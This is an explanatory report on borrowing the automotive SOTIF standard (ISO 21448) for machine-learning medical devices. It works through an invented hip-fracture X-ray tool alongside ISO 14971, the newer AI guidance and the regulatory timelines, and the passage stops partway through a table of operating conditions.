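# SOTIF (ISO 21448) and the handling of rare inputs in machine-learning medical devices

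## What SOTIF is and how a device without a fault can cause harm

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of safety engineering that deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken. The idea comes from the car industry, where automated braking and steering depend on sensors and software that can misread a situation while working as built. The main reference is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022. The standard does not apply to medical devices, but those that use machine learning share the underlying problem because they depend on a model that learned from examples and may receive an input unlike any of them.

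In an invented example, a hospital uses software to flag hip fractures on emergency X-rays. One night the program crashes and the screen shows an error, so the doctors read the X-rays themselves until someone restarts it. The next night the program runs normally and receives the X-ray of a woman with a hip deformed by an old bone disease. The bone looks unlike those in the images the developers used to train the model, and the software reports no fracture, although she has one. Engineers who later checked the code and hardware would find no fault in either.

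### Functional safety and the gap it leaves

Car makers deal with the crash as a matter of functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Their standard for it, the ISO 26262 series, covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that wears out, and systematic failures, such as a software bug in every copy of the product. An engineer working to ISO 26262 starts from what the system should do, asks how a fault could make it do something else, and adds safeguards. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) states that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

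A system that has to interpret its surroundings can cause harm without having a fault. ISO's examples include a function that perceives its environment incorrectly, one that copes badly with variations in sensor input or weather, and a decision algorithm that behaves in ways people did not expect. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly where a system uses machine learning. This is because nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian or a fracture looks like, so there is no full description of correct behaviour to check the system against.

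ISO therefore defines SOTIF separately, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a limit of technical ability, that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and considers a risk unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context at hand. SOTIF therefore allows some remaining risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 takes these definitions of risk and safety unchanged from ISO 26262 but widens the list of causes.

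Functional insufficiencies and systematic faults need different remedies, although both are present in every copy of a product. ISO accepts that an insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but distinguishes the two by their remedies. Fixing a bug restores the behaviour that the designers specified. When the hip software misses a fracture in deformed bone, there may be no earlier or better behaviour to restore, so the developers have to change the model, the specification or the way people use the device.

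### From triggering condition to harm

ISO gives a cause-and-effect model of how an insufficiency leads to injury. In its example, an automated emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

The chain begins with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes with actions and events, so it covers a period of time. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever led the system to misidentify the sign, perhaps the sign's position just beyond a bend. The functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, which was present before the sign came into view.

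Once active, the insufficiency makes one element of the system produce a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Here the perception software reports a vehicle that does not exist. Whether this error affects the car's behaviour depends on the design. If the car brakes on the camera's output alone, the camera has a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the brakes engage only when the radar also detects a vehicle, both elements have to be wrong at the same time, and ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is that of the whole vehicle, which brakes hard on a clear road.

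Even then, the braking may not hurt anyone. On an empty highway, it only annoys the car's occupants. If another car is close behind, the same braking becomes what ISO calls a hazardous event, because the scenario now contains conditions in which the hazard can lead to harm. People may still prevent that harm, for example if the driver behind brakes or swerves in time. ISO treats the car behind and the failure to react in time as contributing factors and uses the word "source" only for the hazard itself, so a manufacturer can't dismiss an accident as a slow driver's mistake.

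The hip X-ray case follows the same path by analogy. The triggering condition is the deformed bone, which activates the model's limited ability to recognise fractures in bone of that shape. The model gives the image a low fracture score, which is the output insufficiency. No other element checks the score, so the device as a whole reports "no fracture". The report is dangerous only because this patient has a fracture and a doctor is about to act on the result. The doctor may still look at the film, disagree and order a CT scan. Otherwise, the patient goes home and walks on a broken hip, the bone shifts, and she needs a larger operation than she would have needed that night.

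Something close to this happened in testing with a deep-learning model for detecting hip fractures, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues evaluated in a 2022 study. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) discusses the study. The model was trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and MobiHealthNews reported that it outperformed human radiologists, but a further audit found errors that would prevent safe use. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* reports that the troublesome errors occurred in cases of atypical anatomy. A model can have a high average score and still make dangerous errors on patients with unusual bones, because they make up too small a share of a test set to move the average much.

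The triggering condition and the condition for harm may be correlated. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that ISO requires developers to account for this dependence if they want to argue that a dangerous situation is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 patients with hip pain has the deformity and 1 in 10 has a fracture. If the two were unrelated, 1 patient in 1,000 would have both. But diseased bone breaks more easily. If 3 in 10 patients with the deformity have a fracture, 3 in 1,000 patients have both, and a developer who multiplied the two separate rates would underestimate how often both occur by a factor of three.

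The other is time. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) criticises ISO's model for having no way to describe sequences of errors. A car's object detector that misses an obstacle in one camera frame usually does no damage, because later frames pick the obstacle up and the car brakes a little harder to compensate. Only a miss that persists, or recurs too often during the approach, causes a collision. A single miss matters more for the hip device, because an emergency examination may consist of only one or two films, with no later frame to correct it.

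Misuse can contribute to harm in two ways. ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, excluding deliberate alteration and intent to cause harm. Direct misuse can itself be a triggering condition, as when a driver activates a highway function in a city and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the system's behaviour but makes it harder to catch or its consequences worse. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free assistant is steering. If a camera should have detected the sleeping driver and did not, the camera has its own functional insufficiency and triggering condition. An accident then requires a steering error, a sleeping driver and a missed detection to coincide. In a hospital, running adult hip software on a child's X-ray would be direct misuse, and accepting its result without looking at the image would be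 indirect misuse.

### Gaps in the specification and limits of ability

Functional insufficiencies come in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is an inadequate, often incomplete, description of what the system should do. ISO gives the example of a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted that sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the short range of a sensor. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The car follows traffic without trouble on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead too late, and the car brakes late and hits it. The radar is equally limited on both roads, but only the curve with the slower vehicle contains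 the triggering condition.

Both forms have counterparts in real X-ray software. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared an AI product with radiologists. The product read a pelvic film as normal although the patient had Paget's disease, which thickens and enlarges bone; 96% of the radiologists recognised the disease. The product's developers had not trained it to identify that condition, so the miss resembles the uncommon road sign. The gap was in what they had set out to detect, and better fracture detection would not have closed it. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports errors of the other form, made by a model that was meant to recognise fractures in children's hips but was not good enough at it on some films. It marked normal growth plates, the bands of cartilage where a young bone lengthens, as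 fractures, with confidence scores above 0.73. It also missed subtle fractures on films of low quality or with part of the hip outside the frame.

The distinction helps developers choose a remedy, but it is less clear for trained models. Much of what the hip software should do is defined only by its training images and the labels radiologists gave them. If those images include no deformed hips, engineers could reasonably attribute the resulting miss to either a gap in the specification or a limit of ability.

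*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the standard's definitions are circular, because a functional insufficiency is defined as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour, while the standard's diagrams show hazardous behaviour as arising from functional insufficiencies. The objection is logically fair, but a development team can break the circle by first deciding, in measurable terms, which behaviour it will count as hazardous. ISO allows for this in its definition of an acceptance criterion. The criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and it may include physical parameters that mark where hazardous behaviour begins. For example, the makers of the hip software might decide to count any missed fracture that is visible to a specialist on the same film. Without such a decision, two teams could apply the standard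 to the same device and disagree about which behaviour is hazardous.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The cause-and-effect model describes a single accident. To organise the work, ISO sorts all scenarios relevant to the system's use into four areas, according to whether the makers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The 2022 standard uses "hazardous" where Czarnecki and Kuwajima, like many engineers, write "unsafe". The examples below apply the scheme to the invented hip device.

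| | Known to the makers | Unknown to the makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: a sharp frontal view of an adult hip, which the device reads correctly | Area 4: a new X-ray detector that nobody has tried and that would make no difference |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: films that cut off part of the hip, on which testers have seen the device miss fractures | Area 3: a bone disease that nobody has tried and that would make the device miss fractures |

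Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. For area 2, they evaluate the risk of each known scenario and change the function until that risk is acceptable. Area 3 is harder because no one can list its scenarios. Developers search for them by testing, and each unsafe scenario they find moves into area 2. Finding it doesn't make anyone safer until a successful fix moves it to area 1. Developers can judge what remains in area 3 only statistically, by showing that hazardous behaviour is rare enough in tests that represent real use.

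Shrinking an area may remove little of the risk, though, because its size represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress. Suppose, for illustration, that the hip software has 40 known unsafe scenarios, all equally harmful when they occur. Thirty-nine are oddities that each occur once in a million examinations, and the fortieth, an incomplete view of the hip, occurs once in 200. Per million examinations, the oddities together account for 39 and the incomplete view for 5,000. A team that fixed all the oddities would have almost emptied area 2 but removed less than 1% of the risk. Risk also depends on severity, which is why ISO states the final goal as an argument that the residual risk, the risk remaining after all measures, is sufficiently low.

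### The loop of activities

ISO 21448 arranges the work in nine clauses:

- Clause 5: specify the function and design the system.
- Clause 6: identify hazards, evaluate them and set acceptance criteria.
- Clause 7: look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.
- Clause 8: modify the function where the risk is too high.
- Clause 9: plan verification and validation, including validation targets.
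- Clause 10: evaluate the known scenarios.
- Clause 11: evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios.
- Clause 12: judge the overall result and recommend for or against release.
- Clause 13: watch the system in operation.

The process loops back through clause 8, even though the clauses are numbered in sequence. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, developers start with the specification and then rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, which is how readily the people involved could avert the harm. If a hazard has negligible severity or people can easily control it, the team doesn't need to search for causes. For other hazards, the team looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimates how likely they are to produce the hazard. Whenever the risk fails the acceptance criteria, during this analysis or later in testing, the team modifies the system, updates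 the specification and repeats the analysis. Under clause 8, the team can improve an algorithm, restrict the function or hand authority back to a person, and the last two have obvious analogues in a hospital.

The same cycle continues while the system is in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that, before release, developers must define a process for monitoring the system in the field, because new hazards or triggering conditions may emerge and earlier assumptions, such as those about traffic rules, may stop being true. A manufacturer shows compliance by meeting the objectives of each clause and documenting the evidence, since ISO prescribes no single test that a system could pass permanently.

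### What the standard covers and leaves out

ISO 21448 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. Typical examples are automated emergency braking and all levels of driving automation, from simple assistance (level 1) to a car that needs no driver anywhere (level 5). ISO does not intend the standard for existing functions with well-established testing methods, such as airbags.

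SOTIF excludes several sources of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults, and a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyberattacks. SOTIF also excludes deliberate abuse and hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. Abuse can be hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse. In a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the example of abuse is a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real ones. A driver who merely stops paying attention is misusing the system in a way its maker could expect and has to plan for.

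Software that reads X-rays falls outside this scope. Its makers follow medical risk-management rules and have no regulatory obligation to follow a vehicle standard. But the description of functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation would fit the hip software almost unchanged, which is why the method is worth borrowing.

### From driver assistance to other machines

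The standard's scope has already grown once. In January 2019, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) as a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document. Its 54 pages concentrated on emergency braking and on driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where a human driver still watches the road, and included no clause on the operation phase. The full standard of June 2022 has 181 pages, covers all levels of automation, reworks the definitions to clarify the hazard model and adds clause 13 on operation. ISO is now preparing a second edition, and the study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The draft has the same title and scope statement as the 2022 standard, so there is no sign yet that the second edition will extend beyond road vehicles.

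In December 2024, ISO published a separate document on artificial intelligence in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026), ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, SOTIF covers hazards from inadequate performance when no component is faulty, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to the less predictable risks of machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance and needs no awareness of traffic. It leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards but addresses the AI model in more detail, with a causal model of AI errors and a dataset life cycle that runs from requirements to maintenance.

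ISO also concedes in ISO/PAS 8800 that AI applications vary too widely, and change too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee acceptable risk. The document therefore focuses on how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements.

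SOTIF is also being extended beyond road vehicles. A different ISO committee is drafting ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, and opened the committee draft for study and ballot on 19 May 2026. The draft scope keeps most of the car standard's exclusions, with a machinery standard in place of ISO 26262. It also excludes machines that continue learning after development ends, an exclusion that developers of medical software may find familiar. If an excavator kept learning as it dug, its behaviour could change so that the evidence supporting its release no longer applied. The same would be true of fracture software that retrained itself on each hospital's films.

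## Where SOTIF fits among the rules for medical devices

Medical devices have their own risk standard, ISO 14971. Its third edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), sets out how a manufacturer should find, judge and reduce a device's risks from first design to disposal. It covers software that is itself a medical device, so the makers of the hip software would follow it. Regulators have recognised the standard and countries worldwide have adopted it, according to BSI/AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a joint guide from the British Standards Institution and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. Anyone who wants to use SOTIF methods in medicine has to fit them into the ISO 14971 process.

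### How ISO 14971 works

The manufacturer starts from the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then lists hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A hazard can cause harm only after a sequence of events leads to a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard, and this exposure does not always cause harm.

One hazard of the hip software is incorrect diagnostic information. In the case of the woman with diseased bone, the sequence of events starts when she arrives and ends when the doctor accepts the result. The hazardous situation is that her hip is broken but the staff treat her as if it were not, and the harm occurs when the bone shifts.

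The next step is to estimate the risk, which ISO 14971 defines as the car standard does. Risk managers commonly split the probability of harm in two:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose 100,000 patients have hip X-rays and 10,000 of them have a fracture. The software wrongly clears 500 of the patients with fractures, and 1 in 5 of those 500 comes to harm before anyone corrects the error. If we simplify by counting every wrong clearance as a hazardous situation, P1 is 500 in 100,000, or 0.005, and P2 is 0.2. The probability of harm is their product, 0.001, or 100 patients in 100,000.

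Whether that is acceptable depends on criteria the manufacturer has set in advance. ISO requires objective criteria but doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. If the estimated risk doesn't meet the criteria, the manufacturer has to control it, preferably by changing the design, then by adding a protective measure, and last by warning or training users. Retraining the model on diseased bone would lower P1, and a compulsory second reading by a radiologist would lower P2. The manufacturer also has to check whether a control creates new risks. A second reading, for example, could delay treatment for other patients in the queue.

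Finally, the manufacturer judges the overall residual risk, which is all the remaining risks taken together. The criteria for this judgement can differ from those for individual risks, because many small risks may add up to a large one. If the result is acceptable, the manufacturer tells users about the significant residual risks and reviews the whole process before selling the device.

### Matching the terms

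Different ISO committees wrote the car standard and the medical one, and some words have different meanings in the two.

| ISO 21448 (cars) | Nearest match in ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazard | False friend: the car standard ties it to the behaviour of the whole vehicle |
| Triggering condition | Part of the sequence of events | Medicine has no separate term |
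| Functional insufficiency | Part of the sequence of events | Medicine has no separate term |
| Hazardous event | Hazardous situation | Close match |
| Operational design domain | Intended use | Intended use also includes the medical purpose |
| Direct and indirect misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Medicine does not divide it into two kinds |
| Acceptance criterion | Criterion for risk acceptability | False friend: "acceptance criteria" has another meaning in medical machine learning |
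| Validation target | None | A manufacturer has to add it |
| Unknown hazardous scenario | None | A manufacturer has to add it |
| Residual risk | Residual risk | Same meaning, but medicine weighs it against benefit |

The mismatch over "hazard" is easy to overlook because the automotive and medical definitions both begin with "potential source of harm". ISO 21448 adds that hazardous behaviour of the vehicle causes this source. A car's hazard therefore appears only after a triggering condition has activated an insufficiency and the car has, for example, braked for no reason. In medicine, a hazard may be present from the start. The radiation from an X-ray machine is a hazard even when the machine works perfectly and the room is empty. An engineer who applied the car definition to a medical device would list only what the device might do wrong and could leave out the radiation, since SOTIF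 excludes harm that comes directly from the technology.

In car engineering, "acceptance criteria" refers to the level of risk that society can accept, but developers of medical machine learning often use the term for the performance a model has to reach, such as detecting 95% of fractures. A model could meet that figure and still pose an unacceptable risk if most of the fractures it missed were in patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated correctly.

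The car standard does not define benefit. In ISO's example of an acceptance criterion, developers derive a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics, so they compare the harm from the new system with the harm that traffic already causes. ISO 14971 defines benefit as a positive effect on someone's health, on patient management or on public health, and manufacturers weigh the overall residual risk against it. In the fracture example, suppose that doctors working alone would miss 400 of the 10,000 fractures. With the software they miss 250, including 50 they would have caught if the software had not reported "no fracture". The device prevents 200 misses and causes 50, so on balance it helps.

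The balance looks worse if most of those 50 patients have deformed hips, because the software may then leave that group worse off while the average improves. ISO 14971 partly guards against this by requiring the manufacturer to evaluate individual risks before the overall risk, but someone must first have listed deformed bone as a separate risk. The doctor also judges whether to use the device for each patient. ISO 14971 does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure, partly because only a qualified practitioner may know the patient's state of health.

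### Guidance for machine learning

ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices, including software, but gives no specific advice on trained models. The joint British and American guide was the first attempt to fill that gap. It is called AAMI TIR34971:2023 in the United States and BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain, where it came into effect on 31 May 2023. To illustrate the problem, BSI/AAMI describe an image classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Many of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow, and the software learned to recognise the snow.

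In June 2026, ISO (2026) published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It adds no new process or requirements. In the final draft, which went to a vote in February, ISO (2026) comments on each clause of ISO 14971 in order. The risk team, for example, should include people who understand model development, people who know how users behave and people who know the clinical workflow. ISO also advises manufacturers to set a model's performance criteria at the start, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria. The draft distinguishes these criteria from those for risk acceptability.

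Annex A explains bias. The other three annexes hold most of the practical help:

- Annex B gives examples of hazards with the events, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls that go with them.
- Annex C lists questions for finding hazards and characteristics that affect safety.
- Annex D deals with devices that act with some autonomy, on a scale from level 0, manual support, to level 5, full autonomy with continuous learning.

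The most detailed review so far is *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) by NSF, a testing and certification organisation. NSF considers Annex B the most valuable part. The annex's 15 rows cover problems such as poor data, overfitting (a model that matches its training data too closely to work on new data) and overtrust by users. In SOTIF terms, these problems belong to different stages of an accident, since overfitting is one cause of a performance insufficiency and overtrust leads to indirect misuse.

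NSF's main criticism is that the guidance identifies hazards but rarely explains how to measure them. It raises but does not develop the questions of how many patients a test needs, how reliable the labels are and how much performance drift should trigger an alarm. The makers of the hip software would learn that rare bone disease is a concern, but not how many films of it to collect. NSF concedes that this may be appropriate for a technical specification, and a single sample size could hardly suit both a fracture detector and an insulin pump. Manufacturers still need a specific number, so they have to find the statistical methods elsewhere.

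Reviewers disagree about how to use the document. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, recommends it "especially as a checklist", although it finds the concepts inconsistent. NSF warns against using it as a checklist and points out that the specification itself says the Annex C questions are not one. NSF's argument is stronger for rare inputs, because a team that only checks listed hazards has no reason to look for unlisted ones.

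The ISO document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this boundary "leaky" because such models also fit the document's definition of machine learning. A manufacturer that adapts a large general-purpose image model to classify fractures would have to decide whether the exclusion applies and defend that decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still consulting on generative devices and issued a discussion paper on them in August (FDA, 2026).

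### Whether ISO 14971 already does the job

The obvious objection to borrowing SOTIF is that medicine doesn't need it, because ISO 14971, unlike ISO 26262, never dealt only with malfunctions. *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), points out that ISO 14971 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, without limiting the kinds of risk. Johner Institute's *Functional safety* traces the functional-safety requirements for medical electrical equipment to a separate standard, IEC 60601-1, which covers essential performance and what happens when a single fault occurs. A fracture missed by a device that has no fault has therefore always belonged in the ISO 14971 risk file.

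Regulators have also been asking about triggering conditions under other names. The Johner Institute describes an FDA guidance document on radiological imaging that lists much the same sources of error a SOTIF engineer would start with, such as implants, patient movement, positioning, X-ray dose and different software versions.

SOTIF adds no category of harm that ISO 14971 leaves out, and a skilled team could do everything in SOTIF under ISO 14971's headings. The case for borrowing SOTIF therefore depends on whether it makes teams do work they could otherwise skip.

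SOTIF, for example, separates the trigger from the weakness it activates. In the illustration, a risk file might contain a single line for missed fractures, with a rate of 500 in 10,000. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 patients with fractures also have deformed bone, and the software misses the fracture in 150 of them. It then misses half of the fractures in deformed bone but only about 1 in 28 of the rest (350 of 9,700). ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to split the line because the deformity is part of the sequence of events. A form with a column for triggering conditions makes it easier to see when they have been left out. The split also changes the remedy, since the manufacturer could tell hospitals not to use the software on patients with known bone disease while it collects more films.

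SOTIF's more substantial addition is the duty to estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. The medical process works mainly from hazards and hazardous situations that the manufacturer has identified, and its check on the completeness of risk control covers only those. As BSI/AAMI write, "To manage a risk, however, one has to be aware that the risk exists." Manufacturers usually find risks through clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices, they note, and such experience may be lacking for AI. ISO 21448 has a separate clause on unknown scenarios, for which ISO expects documented validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and a documented evaluation of the residual risk. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which discusses the 2019 version, stresses that SOTIF assumes a model will meet situations absent from its training data and offers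 a method for reducing them. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information after a device goes on sale, which will expose some of these scenarios, but by then patients may have been harmed.

SOTIF also requires validation targets, the values that developers use to argue that they have met an acceptance criterion. ISO's examples include a test drive of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets, and the right target depends on the market and the conditions of use. For the hip software, the target for a hospital with many elderly patients might differ from the target for a sports clinic. ISO 21448 doesn't supply the numbers either, but it partly addresses NSF's complaint about missing quantities, because a manufacturer who follows it has to choose the numbers and defend them.

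These are arguments about good practice, and they are weaker for a manufacturer that already tests by subgroup, searches for unforeseen failures and sets numerical targets. Such a manufacturer would gain mostly new terminology and might confuse two meanings of "hazard". For a device with few possible inputs, such as a thermometer, the extra analysis would probably not be worth the effort. Where SOTIF is useful, it makes sense to add its missing pieces to the existing ISO 14971 file. A second risk process for SOTIF would create the kind of parallel structure that NSF praises ISO/TS 24971-2 for avoiding.

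### Has anyone applied ISO 21448 to a medical device?

One search each of the web, PubMed and a preprint archive in early December 2026 found no standard, regulator or published study that applies ISO 21448 itself to a medical device. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because manufacturers rarely publish their risk files and a company could be using the method internally. The benefits described above therefore rest on reasoning, since there is no published comparison of how many dangerous inputs a medical team finds with and without SOTIF.

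The search did find some related work. *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* applies a method from the car industry to the operating room, but the method covers security threats, which SOTIF excludes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report for all industries, and its definition of equipment includes medical equipment. A note in it refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations but doesn't explain how to use that standard outside cars. In *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)*, the software company Ansys offers SOTIF analysis in its safety tool for "other safety domains", so a medical team could already buy the software.

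### The legal position in December 2026

A medical manufacturer may voluntarily use ISO 21448 as a source of methods and evidence, but following it does not replace any medical requirement. Medical regulators' expectations overlap with SOTIF in two areas, foreseeable misuse and robustness, which means that performance holds up when inputs and conditions vary.

In the United States, the main document on AI devices is still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, contains recommendations that would not be legally binding even in final form. According to the Johner Institute, FDA wants manufacturers to describe the training data, test performance in patient subgroups and explain the model's limitations on the label, all of which bear on robustness. Manufacturers would also describe in detail how users interact with the device, which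 would reveal misuse such as uncritical acceptance of the output. The institute finds little in the risk-management part that is specific to AI. MedTech Dive adds that developers have to train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients. For the hip software, this would mean including some patients with diseased bone, but a representative sample contains few of them and might not reveal how badly the model performs on them.

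FDA had the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. On 1 October 2026 it moved the document to its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final and lets a manufacturer have planned changes to a model approved in advance. The makers of the hip software could use such a plan to retrain it on newly collected films of diseased bone without a new submission.

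The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance, and to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Diagnostic software such as the hip program would normally qualify. Its makers would have to assess risks under foreseeable misuse and make the system resilient to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, a requirement close to SOTIF's concern with triggering conditions.

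Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Johner Institute reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028. The technical standards are also incomplete. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act, but by late November 2026 the list included only one such standard, on quality management. The standards on risk management and robustness were still drafts. Until they are final, a manufacturer has to justify its own choice of robustness tests. It could use a SOTIF analysis for this, but citing ISO 21448 would not create a presumption of compliance.

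## Stating what the device is for and which inputs it accepts

A manufacturer that borrows SOTIF methods begins with clause 5, which requires a description of the function and the conditions in which it should work. Car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The makers of the hip software need a medical counterpart before they can judge any rare input. If they have not written down whether the software accepts films of diseased bone, nobody can say whether the device failed when it missed the woman's fracture or was used outside its scope.

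### How car makers write the boundary

The most widely used definition of the ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard behind the levels of driving automation. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) explain in *Setting AI in context* that it covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The maker of a motorway assistant might, for example, allow divided roads, daylight and speeds up to 110 km/h, and rule out snow, whereas a level 5 car has no such limits.

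Conditions also interact. The motorway assistant may cope with 110 km/h and with heavy rain, but not with both at once, and a plain list of ranges would allow the combination. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on each other.

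Engineers disagree about how to set the ODD's boundary. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and their suppliers. One engineer's team starts from a use case, explores where that use would happen, and derives the ODD from what it finds. Another interviewee starts with a provisional ODD, derives use cases from it, and adjusts the two "back and forth" until they agree, widening the ODD as the team learns what the system can do. All 13 complained that the ODD has no standard format. Most also wanted engineers to describe a second zone, beyond the ODD, in which the system performs worse but remains safe.

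The device's purpose and accepted inputs are defined first because every later requirement depends on them. A target such as "detect 95% of fractures" has no definite meaning until someone decides which films count. *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* covered 632 tests of a hip-fracture system in emergency departments between March and August 2019. The researchers excluded 45 of them, about 1 in 14, because the image was poor, showed a child, or was the wrong kind, such as a chest film or a CT scan. The algorithm detected 91% of the fractures in the remaining 587 images. That figure does not measure how the system handles the other 45, which hospital staff had also submitted.

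### Four medical axes

Medical regulators already ask for most of what an ODD contains. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their work, lists the elements of an intended-use statement in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). They include the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the environment, contraindications, and the software's inputs and outputs. For rare inputs, it helps to arrange the conditions along four axes:

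- Patient: age, anatomy, diseases and implants.
- Acquisition: the scanner, the view and the quality of the image.
- Care setting: where staff use the device and what happens after it gives a result.
- User: who reads the result, and with what training.

The care setting is the easiest part of the statement to neglect, because it doesn't change the image. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, reviewed five fracture-detection products in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). NICE's guideline recommends that a radiologist or other trained reporter give a definitive report before the patient leaves, but clinical experts told NICE that the report can take days or weeks. The same missed fracture might therefore go uncorrected for an hour in one hospital and two weeks in another.

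*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) redefines the ODD as a "clinical operating domain" that includes the setting, the type of imaging, the patient category, the procedure, the contraindications and a reversibility window, the time during which staff can still undo an error. The framework is conceptual and nobody has validated it, but the window is a useful addition. A dentist can revise a plan for orthodontic aligners more easily than replace bone that a robot has drilled away. For the hip software, the window closes when the patient puts weight on the broken hip and the bone shifts.

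### The hip software's intended purpose

The manufacturer might state the invented device's intended purpose as follows. The software analyses frontal X-rays of the hip or pelvis from adults who come to an emergency department with a suspected hip fracture. It marks each X-ray "fracture suspected" or "no fracture" to help the clinician who reads it first. It does not replace that reading or the later radiology report.

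The statement leaves many cases open, so the makers add a table of operating conditions. This illustrative version shows their position halfway through development.

| Axis | Included | Excluded | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Adults with a suspected hip fracture | Children; patients with an implant in the painful hip | Bone disease; an implant in the other hip |
| Acquisition | Complete frontal films from a fixed X-ray machine | CT scans; films that cut off part of the hip | Images from a portable machine at the bedside |
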